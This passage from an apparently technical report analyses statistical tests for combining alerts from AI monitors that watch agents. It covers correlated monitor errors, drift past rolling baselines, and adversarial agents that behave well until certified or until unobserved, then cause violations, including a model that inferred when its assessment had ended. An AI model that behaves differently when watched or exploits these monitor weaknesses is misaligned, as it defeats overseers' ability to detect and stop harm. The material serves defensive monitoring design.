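When both alert probabilities are known, the SPRT and the likelihood-ratio e-process keep the same running total and raise the alarm at almost the same point. The SPRT also has a lower boundary where it gives an all-clear, while an e-process in its usual form can only raise an alarm or continue.

The SPRT's all-clear lets developers stop watching a harmless agent, and it comes with a limit on the miss rate. If both alert rates are right, Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem also applies. The test suits a fault that developers can reproduce at will, such as a known software bug, because they can measure the alert rate under H1 as accurately as the rate under H0.

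E-processes need an accurate model only of ordinary behaviour, for which developers have by far the most data. The developer can revise H1 during a run, check the evidence at any time and continue past a planned deadline without raising the false-alarm probability above alpha. E-processes never give an all-clear, but this matters little when an agent runs permanently and the monitors would stay on anyway. It matters more for an agent that finishes after a hundred windows, because if no alarm has sounded by then, the developer has no known limit on the chance of a miss.

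A developer who wants an all-clear without claiming to know H1 exactly can specify the mildest problem that the test must catch. The test can then use the likelihood ratio averaged over several alert rates for the upper boundary, and the likelihood ratio for the mildest problem alone for the lower boundary. If the mildest problem raises the alert rate to 0.005, the probability of a wrong all-clear is at most 1% for any constant rate of 0.005 or higher. Harmless agents then wait about 96 windows on average for an all-clear, compared with 34 in the original test.

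## When monitors make the same mistakes

The test multiplies likelihood ratios as if the alerts were independent, so a developer who knows every monitor's alert rate exactly can still get the test's error rates badly wrong. Some activity is hard to judge, and monitors from different companies may all misread the same unusual but harmless command. If monitors share a model, a prompt or an input, a flaw in it affects all of them. Alerts can also depend on one another over time, because successive windows come from the same agent run and the cause of one alert is often still present in the next window.

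### Counting one piece of evidence several times

Suppose m monitors are exact copies of one another, and let L be the running likelihood ratio of any one of them. The fusion centre multiplies the m equal ratios and gets L^m, although the evidence is only L. It raises the alarm when L^m reaches 1/alpha, which happens as soon as L reaches (1/alpha)^(1/m). By Ville's inequality, the probability that L ever gets that high under H0 is at most

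alpha^(1/m).

With an alpha of 0.001, the limit on false alarms rises to 0.1 for three copies and 0.71 for twenty. By the same argument applied to 1/L under H1, the limit on misses rises from beta to about beta^(1/m). With a beta of 0.01, that is 0.22 for three copies and 0.79 for twenty.

The actual error rates can come close to these upper limits. If the twenty monitors in the running example are copies, they all send alerts in the same windows. The first window with alerts adds 46 to the total and sets off the alarm, while 26 windows without alerts produce an all-clear. A harmless agent triggers an alert within 26 windows with probability 2.6%, 26 times the budget. The test misses 77% of misbehaving agents because they trigger no alerts in those 26 windows.

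Most monitors are neither copies nor independent. For Gaussian scores there is a simple formula for the cases in between. Suppose k monitors have scores that shift by the same amount under H1, with correlation ρ between every pair. If the fusion centre adds up their log-likelihood ratios as if they were independent, the total has the right average but its variance is too large by a factor of

V = 1 + (k − 1)ρ.

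The false-alarm limit then weakens to alpha^(1/V), where V is 1 for independent monitors and k for copies. A test that accounts for the correlation keeps its limits, but it gains only k/V times as much information per window as a test on one monitor, so k/V is the effective number of monitors.

### Nine judges and about two votes

The statistician Leslie Kish used the same formula in survey sampling in 1965. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied it to nine language models that judge text. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the MNLI and SNLI datasets, they read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose between two hypotheses. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset and counted the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct.

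| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between two judges' errors | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy of nine independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Shortfall, in percentage points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

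The prediction comes from a simulation in which each judge makes its usual errors for items of similar difficulty, independently of the others. On MNLI, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one in the simulation. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Adding judges helped little. Five judges were already worth 1.96 independent votes on average, and at a correlation of 0.391 the formula gives at most 2.56 for a panel of any size. Other ways of combining the votes also helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using a standard method that estimates each judge's error pattern, but neither closed more than 11% of the shortfall on any dataset. Weighting by the correlations closed 21% on a fourth dataset, of preference judgements, but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the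 correlation to 0.456.

Some of these shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. On 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, fewer than half of the annotators chose the "correct" label. But ambiguity explains little of the result, because the effective number rose only to 2.67 on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

### Applying the figure to twenty monitors

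For twenty monitors with a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 20/(1 + 19 × 0.391), or about 2.4 effective monitors. If alerts were as correlated as these votes, even a test that correctly accounted for the correlation would need about 200 windows to catch a misbehaving agent, instead of 24. A test that ignored the correlation would still decide quickly but would often be wrong. For Gaussian scores with a small shift, Wald's approximation predicts that such a test would raise false alarms on 25% of harmless agents and miss 43% of misbehaving ones.

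The figure of 2.4 is only a rough guide, mainly because false alerts are much rarer than the judges' errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models err together. If each errs with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, both err with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

Kohli's judges were wrong on about a third of the MNLI items. At that error rate, a correlation of 0.391 makes two judges err together 1.8 times as often as independent judges would. If two monitors each send a false alert in 0.1% of windows, the same correlation makes simultaneous false alerts about 390 times as common as they would be if the monitors were independent.

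When two monitors make the same mistakes, a second alert in the same window adds almost no evidence. If their correlation is 0.391 under both hypotheses, two simultaneous alerts are about 10 times as probable under H1 as under H0, compared with 100 times if the monitors were independent. The ratio is nearly the same when only one of them alerts. The pair still provides 1.6 times as much information as one monitor, somewhat more than the 1.44 from Kish's formula, because most alerts come from only one of the two.

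An error correlation combines false alerts, which occur under H0, with misses, which occur under H1. A sequential test needs the dependence between monitors under each hypothesis separately. The judges all read the same text with the same prompt, so monitors that read different records might be less correlated.

The judges vote once on each item, but the fusion centre receives alerts about an agent over many windows. Waiting longer reduces the harm from shared mistakes if the mistakes in one window are independent of those in the next, but not if the monitors share a blind spot for the whole run. Suppose 5% of misbehaving agents work in a way that no monitor detects, so that they trigger alerts no more often than harmless agents do. The test will clear nearly all of them, and the miss rate will stay near 5% or above even if the developer sets beta to 0.01%.

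### Monitors from different companies

Buying monitors from different suppliers is an obvious way to reduce shared mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much this helps, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

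Kohli's results support the same conclusion. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families, and a panel with the best judge from each family was worth only 1.93 votes.

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge true and false claims, and read their verdicts with probes on internal activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' individual error rates, which varied widely from pair to pair, affected this share about as much as the correlation did.

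This finding does not apply to rare false alerts. At an alert rate of 0.1%, the term with ρ makes up nearly all of the probability that two monitors err together. Lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would therefore cut simultaneous false alerts by about 28%.

A developer can also choose models by how they write. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how well two models' responses compress together, after correcting for length and byte frequency. Responses that share more structure compress better as a pair. Across 38 models, pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Groups of five models chosen for diversity gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than other groups of similar ability. The method needs no labelled data, but the gain is modest, and Tieman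 and Markou did not test agents.

Developers can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", in separate questions. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. For monitors, the pair could be "the user authorised this command" and "the user did not authorise this command". The check gives only a lower bound on shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

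### Repeated alerts in one run

When each monitor's alerts are correlated over time, the test can exceed its error budget even if the monitors are independent of one another. Suppose that after each alert there is a 50% chance that the same monitor sends another in the next window, while its average alert rate under H0 stays at 0.001. In the twenty-monitor example, a burst of four to six alerts is enough to trigger an alarm, depending on when it starts. Single bursts alone then cause false alarms in about 2% of harmless runs, twenty times the budget.

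The exact remedy is to divide the probability of each window's alerts under H1, given everything so far, by the same conditional probability under H0. The product of these ratios is the correct likelihood ratio for the whole run. Suppose the chance of a repeat is 50% under H0 and 60% under H1. A repeated alert then has a ratio of only 1.2, so ten alerts in a row add about 3.9 to the total instead of 23.

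The drawback is that the developer has to learn these conditional probabilities. *E-valuator* needed only a few hundred labelled runs in its experiments, but it used a single verifier and fairly short runs. Twenty monitors over hundreds of windows produce far more possible histories.

A cruder method is to ignore a monitor for ten windows after each of its alerts. This does not weaken the false-alarm limit, because whether a window is skipped depends only on earlier alerts. The limit holds as long as the chance of a false alert in each remaining window, given the past, is at most 0.001. When the agent is misbehaving, each monitor sends an alert about once every 100 windows, so the method discards about 9% of its windows.

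### Modelling the alerts jointly

For dependence within a window, the exact remedy is to use the joint probability of all the alerts. *Distributed Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Dependent Sensor Observations* (Zhang, Khanduri and Varshney, 2019) does this for an SPRT on continuous sensor readings. It models the dependence with a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on each other separately from how each behaves alone. The total log-likelihood ratio is then the sum of the individual sensors' log-likelihood ratios plus a term that compares the copulas under H1 and H0.

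One simulation used three sensors, with a limit of 1% on both false alarms and misses. When the readings were dependent under both hypotheses, the ordinary SPRT raised false alarms 2.5% of the time and missed the signal 12.5% of the time. The copula test stayed within the limit, with rates of 0.9% and 0.1%, and needed fewer than 3 observations on average, compared with 12 for the ordinary test. Dependence can speed up a test if it differs between the hypotheses, because the pattern of agreement is then evidence. Monitors that rarely agree about harmless agents but often agree about misbehaving ones would give the same advantage.

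However, the copula test first requires an estimate of the dependence between monitors. Zhang and colleagues used 100 observations to estimate dependence, far more than the test itself needed. *Fusion of Correlated Decisions Using Regular Vine Copulas* (2018), a related study of one-bit decisions, notes that learning the joint distribution requires the raw observations. Monitors would therefore have to send full scores during calibration, even if they later send only bits.

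A developer could instead count how often each combination of alerts occurs, but twenty monitors can produce more than a million combinations per window. Even a single pair is difficult to measure this way, because with a correlation of 0.391, the 1,000 windows of staged misbehaviour from the earlier example would contain only about four in which both monitors sent an alert.

### Treating related monitors as one

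When alerts are rare, the fusion centre can use a much simpler solution and treat a group of monitors as one monitor that sends an alert whenever any member does. The developer then measures the group's alert rate directly, so the estimate includes any dependence between its members within a window.

If the twenty monitors are independent, at least one sends an alert in 2.0% of windows under H0 and in 18.2% under H1. Treating them as a single monitor that alerts whenever any of them does keeps 91% of the information under H1, because two alerts seldom arrive in the same window. By Wald's approximation, the test then takes 26.5 windows on average to catch a misbehaving agent, instead of 24. About 180 of the 1,000 staged windows would contain an alert, enough to estimate the alert rate under H1 fairly precisely.

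If the monitors are copies of one another, the group has the same alert rates as a single monitor. The test then takes about 480 windows, but its error rates stay within the chosen limits.

Pooling does not work for frequent alerts. At the lower cut-off from earlier, each monitor alerts on 27% of ordinary windows, so at least one of twenty independent monitors would alert on 99.8% of them. The developer would have to pool smaller groups or model the dependence between monitors. Pooling also does not remove dependence between windows, so the developer would need to combine it with one of the remedies for repeated alerts.

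### Averaging the evidence

If the developer doesn't know how the monitors depend on one another, the fusion centre can average their likelihood ratios instead of multiplying them. At a fixed time, each ratio is an e-value, a non-negative number whose expected value under H0 is at most 1. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, even when the monitors are dependent, so the average is also an e-value and the false-alarm limit still holds.

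Vovk and Wang proved in *E-values* (2019) that if a method treats all e-values alike and is valid under every kind of dependence, any result it gives above 1 is at most the average of the e-values. Multiplying the e-values is valid if they are independent, or if each has an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier ones. *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020) points out that p-values are much harder to combine when their dependence is unknown.

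Averaging the likelihood ratios of twenty monitors loses no information if the monitors are exact copies, because the average of twenty equal ratios is the same ratio. But averaging takes about seven times as long as the ordinary SPRT when the monitors are independent and all respond to the problem.

A developer who knows which monitors are related can combine the two methods by averaging within each group and multiplying the group averages. For example, 20 monitors might be split into five groups of four, with a different underlying model for each group. The false-alarm limit holds under any dependence within a group, but it requires the groups to be independent. The findings on models from different companies make that assumption risky, so grouping monitors by the data they read may be safer.

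### Monitors that see different histories

The average is valid at a fixed time, but the stopping time of a sequential test can depend on information that one of the monitors does not have.

Suppose one monitor reads an agent's code and another reads its network traffic. The network monitor's likelihood ratio is now 1, and under H0 the next window will either double it or reduce it to zero with equal probability, so its expected value is still 1. If the code monitor has already read the script that is about to run, its alerts may reveal which outcome is coming. A fusion centre that uses those alerts to stop if the ratio is about to fall to zero, and otherwise continues for one more window, ends with a ratio of 1 half the time and 2 the other half. The average is 1.5, so the ratio is no longer a valid e-value at that stopping time.

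*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2024) reports the same effect in a simulation. (A filtration is the information available at each step.) The simulation tested whether a sequence of zeros and ones was random, using an e-process that was valid only for stopping rules based on its own summary of the data. When the test stopped after five zeros in a row, a pattern the summary did not show, the average value of the e-process was 1.39 even though the sequence was random.

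This problem arises when one monitor's past helps predict another's future. Dependence within a window does not cause it if the windows are independent. The fusion centre can avoid the problem by calculating each monitor's alert probability given the past of all the monitors, but this requires much more modelling.

Choe and Ramdas instead apply an "adjuster" to each e-process before averaging. Their default adjuster takes the highest value e that the process has reached so far and replaces it with

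(e − 1 − log e)/(log e)².

The adjusted process is valid for stopping rules that use any of the available information. However, a process has to reach about 140,000 before adjustment to count as 1,000 afterward, which raises the required log-likelihood ratio from 6.9 to 11.9.

For a simple alarm, the fusion centre can do better without adjusters. Choe and Ramdas prove that limits on the probability of crossing a boundary, unlike limits on expected values, still hold without adjustment when more information is included. The largest-total rule, which raises the alarm when any one monitor's e-process reaches 20,000, therefore keeps its false-alarm limit of 0.001 regardless of the other monitors' data. At this alpha, it always raises the alarm at least as early as the average of twenty adjusted processes, because that average cannot reach 1,000 until at least one monitor's e-process has reached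 140,000. The adjusted average is more useful when the fusion centre needs an e-process to combine with other evidence.

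## When behaviour changes during monitoring

An agent can work normally for an hour and then open a web page whose hidden instructions cause it to act against its user. The SPRT, however, assumes that either H0 or H1 holds from the first window to the last. If the problem begins midway, the total mixes evidence from before and after the change, even when the developer knows every alert rate exactly.

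Suppose the twenty monitors send no alerts for 20 windows and the problem then begins. The total is −3.62 by then, so an alarm needs 10.5 units of new evidence instead of 6.9, while an all-clear needs only six more silent windows. Wald's approximation puts the chance of a wrong all-clear at 37%, compared with 1% when the problem is present from the start. If the problem begins in window 27, the test has already ended with an all-clear for 59% of agents.

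Removing the lower boundary keeps the test running but lets evidence for H0 accumulate without limit. At one window a minute, a harmless agent's total falls to about −194 in a day. If the problem then begins, the total takes about 690 windows, or more than 11 hours, just to return to zero.

### Page's CUSUM

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a simple fix for quality control in factories, which is never to let the total fall below zero. His cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, starts at W(0) = 0 and updates the total after each window by

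W(n) = max(0, W(n − 1) + z(n)),

where z(n) is the log-likelihood ratio of everything the monitors did in window n. It raises the alarm when W(n) reaches a threshold b.

A CUSUM is an SPRT with its lower boundary at zero, where the test restarts without giving an all-clear. The total, W(n), is also the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting windows for the problem, including the possibility that it has not started. After an alarm, investigators can therefore use the last window in which the total was zero to estimate when the problem began.

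The table continues the example, with alerts arriving 5, 9, 14, 20 and 23 windows after the 20 silent ones. The spacing is the same as in the original example, where the fifth alert set off the SPRT's alarm.

| Window | SPRT total | CUSUM total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (no alert) | −3.62 | 0 |
| 25 (alert) | −2.21 | 2.13 |
| 29 (alert) | −0.63 | 3.72 |
| 34 (alert) | 0.78 | 5.12 |
| 40 (alert) | 2.01 | 6.35 |
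| 43 (alert) | 3.78 | 8.12 |

With a threshold of 7.5, the CUSUM raises the alarm in window 43, when the SPRT is only about halfway to its upper boundary. The SPRT would have given an all-clear in window 26 if the first alert had arrived two windows later.

Developers already use CUSUM alarms on AI agents. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies them to measures of how surprising an agent's behaviour is. When an alarm fires, the agent returns to an earlier checkpoint before delivering its answer.

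### The theorem that replaces Wald and Wolfowitz's

A CUSUM has no miss probability, because it keeps running until it raises an alarm. Its performance is measured by the mean time to a false alarm, usually written gamma, and the delay between the start of the problem and the alarm. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) explains that no single rule generally gives the shortest delay for every possible starting time.

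In 1971, Gary Lorden proposed judging each rule by its worst case. A rule's score is its largest average delay across all possible combinations of the window in which the problem begins and the record of earlier alerts. The best rule has the lowest score among those with a mean time to a false alarm of at least gamma. A CUSUM's total cannot be negative, so its average delay is longest when the problem begins with the total at zero.

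Lorden proved that the ratio of the CUSUM's score to the best possible score approaches 1 as gamma grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes how he analysed change detectors using one-sided hypothesis tests. His proof derives the lower limit on the delay directly from Wald and Wolfowitz's theorem that the SPRT is optimal. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. Moustakides's proof requires independent observations with one known distribution before the change and another known one after it.

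Each restart of the test takes at least one window and has a probability of at most e^(−b) of ending in a false alarm, where b is the threshold. Setting b = log(gamma) therefore guarantees a mean time to a false alarm of at least gamma windows. Under H1, the total rises on average by the Kullback-Leibler information per window, so for large gamma the detection delay is about log(gamma) divided by that information.

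For a gamma of 34,000 windows, this gives a threshold of 10.4 and a delay of 10.4/0.281, or 37 windows. The guarantee is loose in this example because the total overshoots the threshold and spends most of its time at zero. An approximation that includes these effects gives a necessary threshold of about 7.5 and a worst-case delay of about 28 windows. With the threshold at 10.4, false alarms would be about 18 times rarer than intended.

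### Which one-bit results carry over

With fixed cut-offs, the alerts are still independent and identically distributed before the change and again after it, so Moustakides's theorem applies to them, as Wald and Wolfowitz's did. The loss from using one-bit alerts also applies here.

The cut-off is easier to choose for a CUSUM, which gives no all-clears, so the developer does not have to weigh the delay in catching misbehaving agents against the delay in clearing harmless ones. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that when false alarms are rare, the best cut-off is the one that maximises the information under H1, and that a monitor can use the same cut-off in every window. The monitor therefore no longer has to alternate between two rules.

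Each monitor can also run its own CUSUM and send an alert when the statistic crosses a threshold. If the fusion centre waits until all monitors are above their thresholds at once, the ratio of its detection delay to that of a test with full access to the scores approaches one as false alarms become rarer. But Veeravalli and Banerjee warn that this advantage appears only at unreasonably low false-alarm rates. At moderate rates, a CUSUM on simple one-bit messages can be faster.

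The fusion centre could instead act on the first alert from any monitor. This is inefficient if the problem affects all the monitors at once, because it ignores the evidence from the others. *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection* (2008) shows that this rule is asymptotically optimal when the problem can reach each sensor at a different time and the aim is to detect the earliest change. The rule could suit a fault that spreads from one part of a system to another.

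Level-triggered sampling also works for detecting changes. In *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection*, Fellouris and Moustakides (2012) have the fusion centre run a CUSUM on the sensors' messages. The extra delay again stays bounded with one bit per message if the sensors observe continuously. If they observe in discrete steps, it stays bounded when each message also carries a few bits about the overshoot, and the number of these bits needs to grow only very slowly with gamma.

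The simulations used five sensors whose average reading rose by one standard deviation. The one-bit and two-bit versions performed nearly as well as a CUSUM that received the exact evidence at fixed intervals, and sometimes better. A second bit helped considerably when sensors sent a message every three observations on average, but hardly at all when they sent one every six.

Communication faults do less lasting damage to a CUSUM than to an SPRT. If the fusion centre treats an outage as an absence of alerts, the SPRT may clear the agent permanently. The CUSUM cannot fall below zero, so it loses at most the evidence gathered so far and starts again when the link recovers.

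### False alarms when monitoring never ends

An error budget of 0.1% applies to a single test. In the example, each SPRT on a harmless agent takes about 34 windows, and one test in 1,000 raises a false alarm. If the developer restarts the test after each all-clear, a harmless agent raises a false alarm about every 34,000 windows, or every 24 days at one window a minute. At that rate, 1,000 harmless agents together raise one about every 34 minutes.

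These figures use Wald's approximation. With the exact error rate of 0.042%, false alarms are about 83,000 windows apart. A CUSUM with the same false alarm rate has a worst-case delay of about 31 windows, compared with about 36 for the restarted SPRT. The SPRT's delay is longer because it may first have to offset evidence for H0.

Making false alarms much rarer adds little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of gamma. The table uses the approximation that includes overshoot.

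| Time between false alarms across 1,000 agents | Time per agent | CUSUM threshold | Worst-case average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 minutes | 24 days | 7.5 | 28 windows |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 11.3 | 41 windows |
| 30 days | 82 years | 14.7 | 53 windows |

A minimum mean time to a false alarm is a weaker guarantee than an alpha. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (Song, 2026) distinguishes three guarantees: a minimum mean time to a false alarm, a limit on the probability of one by a set date, and a limit on the probability of ever having one. A CUSUM meets the first, but with probability 1 it eventually raises a false alarm. If the mean time to a false alarm, gamma, is 34,000 windows, a harmless agent has about a 4% chance of a false alarm each day and is almost certain to have one within a year.

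A rule can also have a long mean time to a false alarm and still often raise one early. A rule that raises a false alarm in the first window half the time, and otherwise waits 68,000 windows, has a mean of about 34,000 windows. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by each fixed time.

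Developers who need to limit false alarms over a known period can treat it as one long test. If they do not know how long monitoring will last, they can raise the threshold as time passes. Huang and Veeravalli (2024) show in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* that a CUSUM whose threshold grows with the logarithm of time is asymptotically optimal for limiting both false alarms and long delays over an unknown period.

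The developer can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 0.1%, but detection is then slow. A single e-process gives this guarantee, but as Song points out, the guarantee does not automatically extend to the largest of many e-processes started at different times, which is what a CUSUM tracks. The developer can divide the 0.1% among the starting times, for instance by giving the process that starts in window k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), since these shares add up to 1. Detecting a problem that begins after 30 days then requires log(k(k + 1)/0.001), or about 28 units of evidence, which takes about 100 windows to accumulate.

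The right guarantee about false alarms depends on what an alarm does. If it sends a case to a reviewer for ten minutes, the developer mainly needs to know how many cases arrive per day. If it permanently shuts down a system, a limit on false alarms over the system's whole life may be worth the longer delay in detecting a change.

### When ordinary work changes

A model update or a new kind of task can change the alert rate even when nothing is wrong. If an update raises each monitor's ordinary rate from 0.001 to 0.003, the CUSUM with a threshold of 7.5 raises a false alarm about every 400 windows instead of every 34,000. With 1,000 agents on the new version, there would be more than two false alarms a minute.

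*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that classical methods are impractical for generative AI partly because they require the distribution before the change to be known or very simple. One response is to assume only a range for each alert rate. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) extends Huber's least favourable pair to the CUSUM, provided the two ranges meet certain conditions. This approach also fails if an update moves the ordinary alert rate into the range assumed for a problem.

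An alternative is to keep estimating the ordinary rate from recent data. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested this in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* with five simulated agents that answered questions, learned from one another and stored new facts. The monitor summarised the group's behaviour as one number and raised an alarm when that number left its usual range. When the range was fixed early on, the monitor kept raising false alarms as the agents learned. Estimating the range from the previous 200 steps removed most of them.

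Helm and colleagues then made one agent gradually replace its answers with a fixed phrase, up to 75% of the time. The rolling monitor clearly detected the change when the change took 10 steps. When it took 800 steps, the usual range moved with the agent's behaviour and the monitored number mostly stayed within that range, while the other agents' answers became less accurate.

By 200 steps after a sudden, lasting change, the reference data all come from the new behaviour, so the chance of an alarm returns to its ordinary false-alarm level. A CUSUM with a rolling baseline has the same weakness, although it keeps some evidence from the period when the change was entering the reference data.

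In the twenty-monitor example, suppose the developer re-estimates the ordinary rate every week and the problem raises an agent's alert rate by 20% a week. After 13 weeks the rate has risen more than tenfold. A test that uses the previous week's rate as its baseline would raise alarms about this agent about twice as often as about a harmless one. A test that kept the original baseline would raise one about every seven hours by the sixth week.

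Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can both ignore all legitimate learning and detect every slow attack. They have proved the weakness only for rolling baselines and under simplifying assumptions, including independent scores, which their simulations do not satisfy. A developer can design a safer procedure by also using information that the scores do not contain, such as the date of a model update and the tasks given to each agent.

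1. Recalibrate when there is a known reason, such as a new model version, and not simply because alerts have become more common.
2. Run the new version on a fixed set of tasks and have people or independent checks confirm that its behaviour was harmless. With an alert rate near 0.001, about 200 runs of 50 windows would give a fairly precise upper limit on the new rate.
3. Keep a second CUSUM that uses the original baseline. If it raises an alarm, require a person to explain the rise before the new baseline takes effect.
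4. Carry each agent's current total over to the new test, so that an update does not erase evidence already gathered.

Comparing the agent with others provides a further check. An update should affect all agents on the new version at about the same time, while stolen credentials or hidden instructions may affect only one. The comparison fails if the update itself introduced the problem, so the runs in step 2 need independent checks.

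Those runs can also give the developer a wrong baseline. If an agent behaves unusually well during calibration, the baseline will be too low, which causes false alarms. If the agent triggers many harmless alerts, the baseline will be too high, which can hide later misbehaviour. Helm and colleagues raise the same concern about an adversary who is active while the developer collects reference data.

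Xie recommends suspending calibration guarantees after a detected change and rebuilding them for the new conditions. Until the new calibration is complete, the old error limits do not apply, and a developer could restrict the agent's permissions or send more of its work to human reviewers.

### Systems that respond to being monitored

In *Sequential change detection revisited* (2008), Moustakides shows that Lorden's criterion measures the detection delay against an adversary who sees all the data and chooses the worst moment for the change. The CUSUM is therefore the best protection against an agent that can choose only when to start misbehaving. This result assumes that the alerts follow the fixed distribution in H1 after the change, which is not true if the agent changes its behaviour in response to the monitors.

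*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, an October 2026 paper by Inderjeet Singh, examines what a test can still guarantee. An evaluator records whether each task ends in a bad outcome and may eventually issue a certificate. The certificate is permanent, and nobody inspects the tasks that follow. An adversary can tell when the certificate is issued and still has access to the system afterwards. It does nothing before the certificate is issued, so the evaluator's records have exactly the same distribution as those of an unattacked system.

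The paper's main test is a likelihood-ratio test of a low reference rate of bad outcomes against a high rate q. It issues the certificate once the evidence against the high rate is strong enough, so the certificate resembles an SPRT's all-clear. If the chance of a bad outcome, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or above q throughout the assessment, the probability of issuing a certificate stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee holds even with an adversary present, but it covers only behaviour during the assessment.

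No test can extend the promise to uninspected work under these assumptions. Before the certificate, the attacked and unattacked systems produce identical records, so any evaluator certifies both equally often. Let v be the rate of bad outcomes under attack and p the rate without it. If the evaluator certifies unattacked systems with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is now the chance of withholding a certificate, the adversary can cause an average of at least

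H·(v − p)·(1 − γ)

extra bad outcomes in the next H uninspected tasks. With rates of 10% and 1% and a 95% chance of certification, this is about 86 in 1,000 tasks. A longer or stricter assessment does not reduce the number unless it also certifies fewer unattacked systems.

Singh tested the effect with software agents that handled simulated banking tasks. After certification, each of 48 runs continued for four tasks, once with the attack and once without. Security violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the attack and in none of the 191 valid tasks without it. In another experiment, a language model received only noisy hints about whether the assessment had ended. On average, it put the probability that the assessment was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards, so keeping the certificate secret may not be enough.

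Continued monitoring with the power to stop the system changes the result. Singh's monitor averages likelihood ratios over many possible rates of bad outcomes above a reference rate p0 and permanently stops the system when the average reaches 1/alpha. The false-alarm limit of alpha holds as before, if the conditional rate without an attack never exceeds p0. Whatever the adversary does, the number of recorded bad outcomes beyond p0 times the number of tasks stays below roughly

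√(½·H·(log(H/alpha) + (1 − p0)/(4·p0))) + 1.

With p0 = 10% and alpha = 0.1%, the limit is 27 extra bad outcomes in 100 tasks and 304 in 10,000, so it falls from 27% of the tasks to 3%. The guarantee is much weaker for rare outcomes. With p0 = 0.1%, the limit for 10,000 tasks is over 1,150 extra bad outcomes, although only ten bad outcomes would normally be expected.

This result depends on the averaging. With a single alternative rate, an adversary can keep the rate of bad outcomes just low enough for the total to drift downwards (below 0.0039 in the twenty-monitor example), and cause extra bad outcomes in proportion to the number of tasks. A CUSUM designed for a single H1 has the same weakness, because the total keeps drifting back towards zero while the agent's rate stays below 0.0039.

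Singh also tested the monitor against an attacker that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current value. Over 24 planned tasks, average violations fell from 12.0 without monitoring to 3.8 with this monitor and 4.7 with one that used a single alternative rate. Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without an attack. Much of the reduction came from stopping the agents early, after they had completed an average of 12.2 tasks. Violations per completed task fell from 0.50 to about 0.31.

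The limit applies to the number of recorded outcomes, and Singh assumes the records are trustworthy. Alerts from AI monitors are a less reliable record, because an agent may learn to cause harm without triggering them. The same formula would then limit the number of extra alerts but not the amount of harm. It also doesn't help if a single action does irreversible damage before the monitor stops the system.
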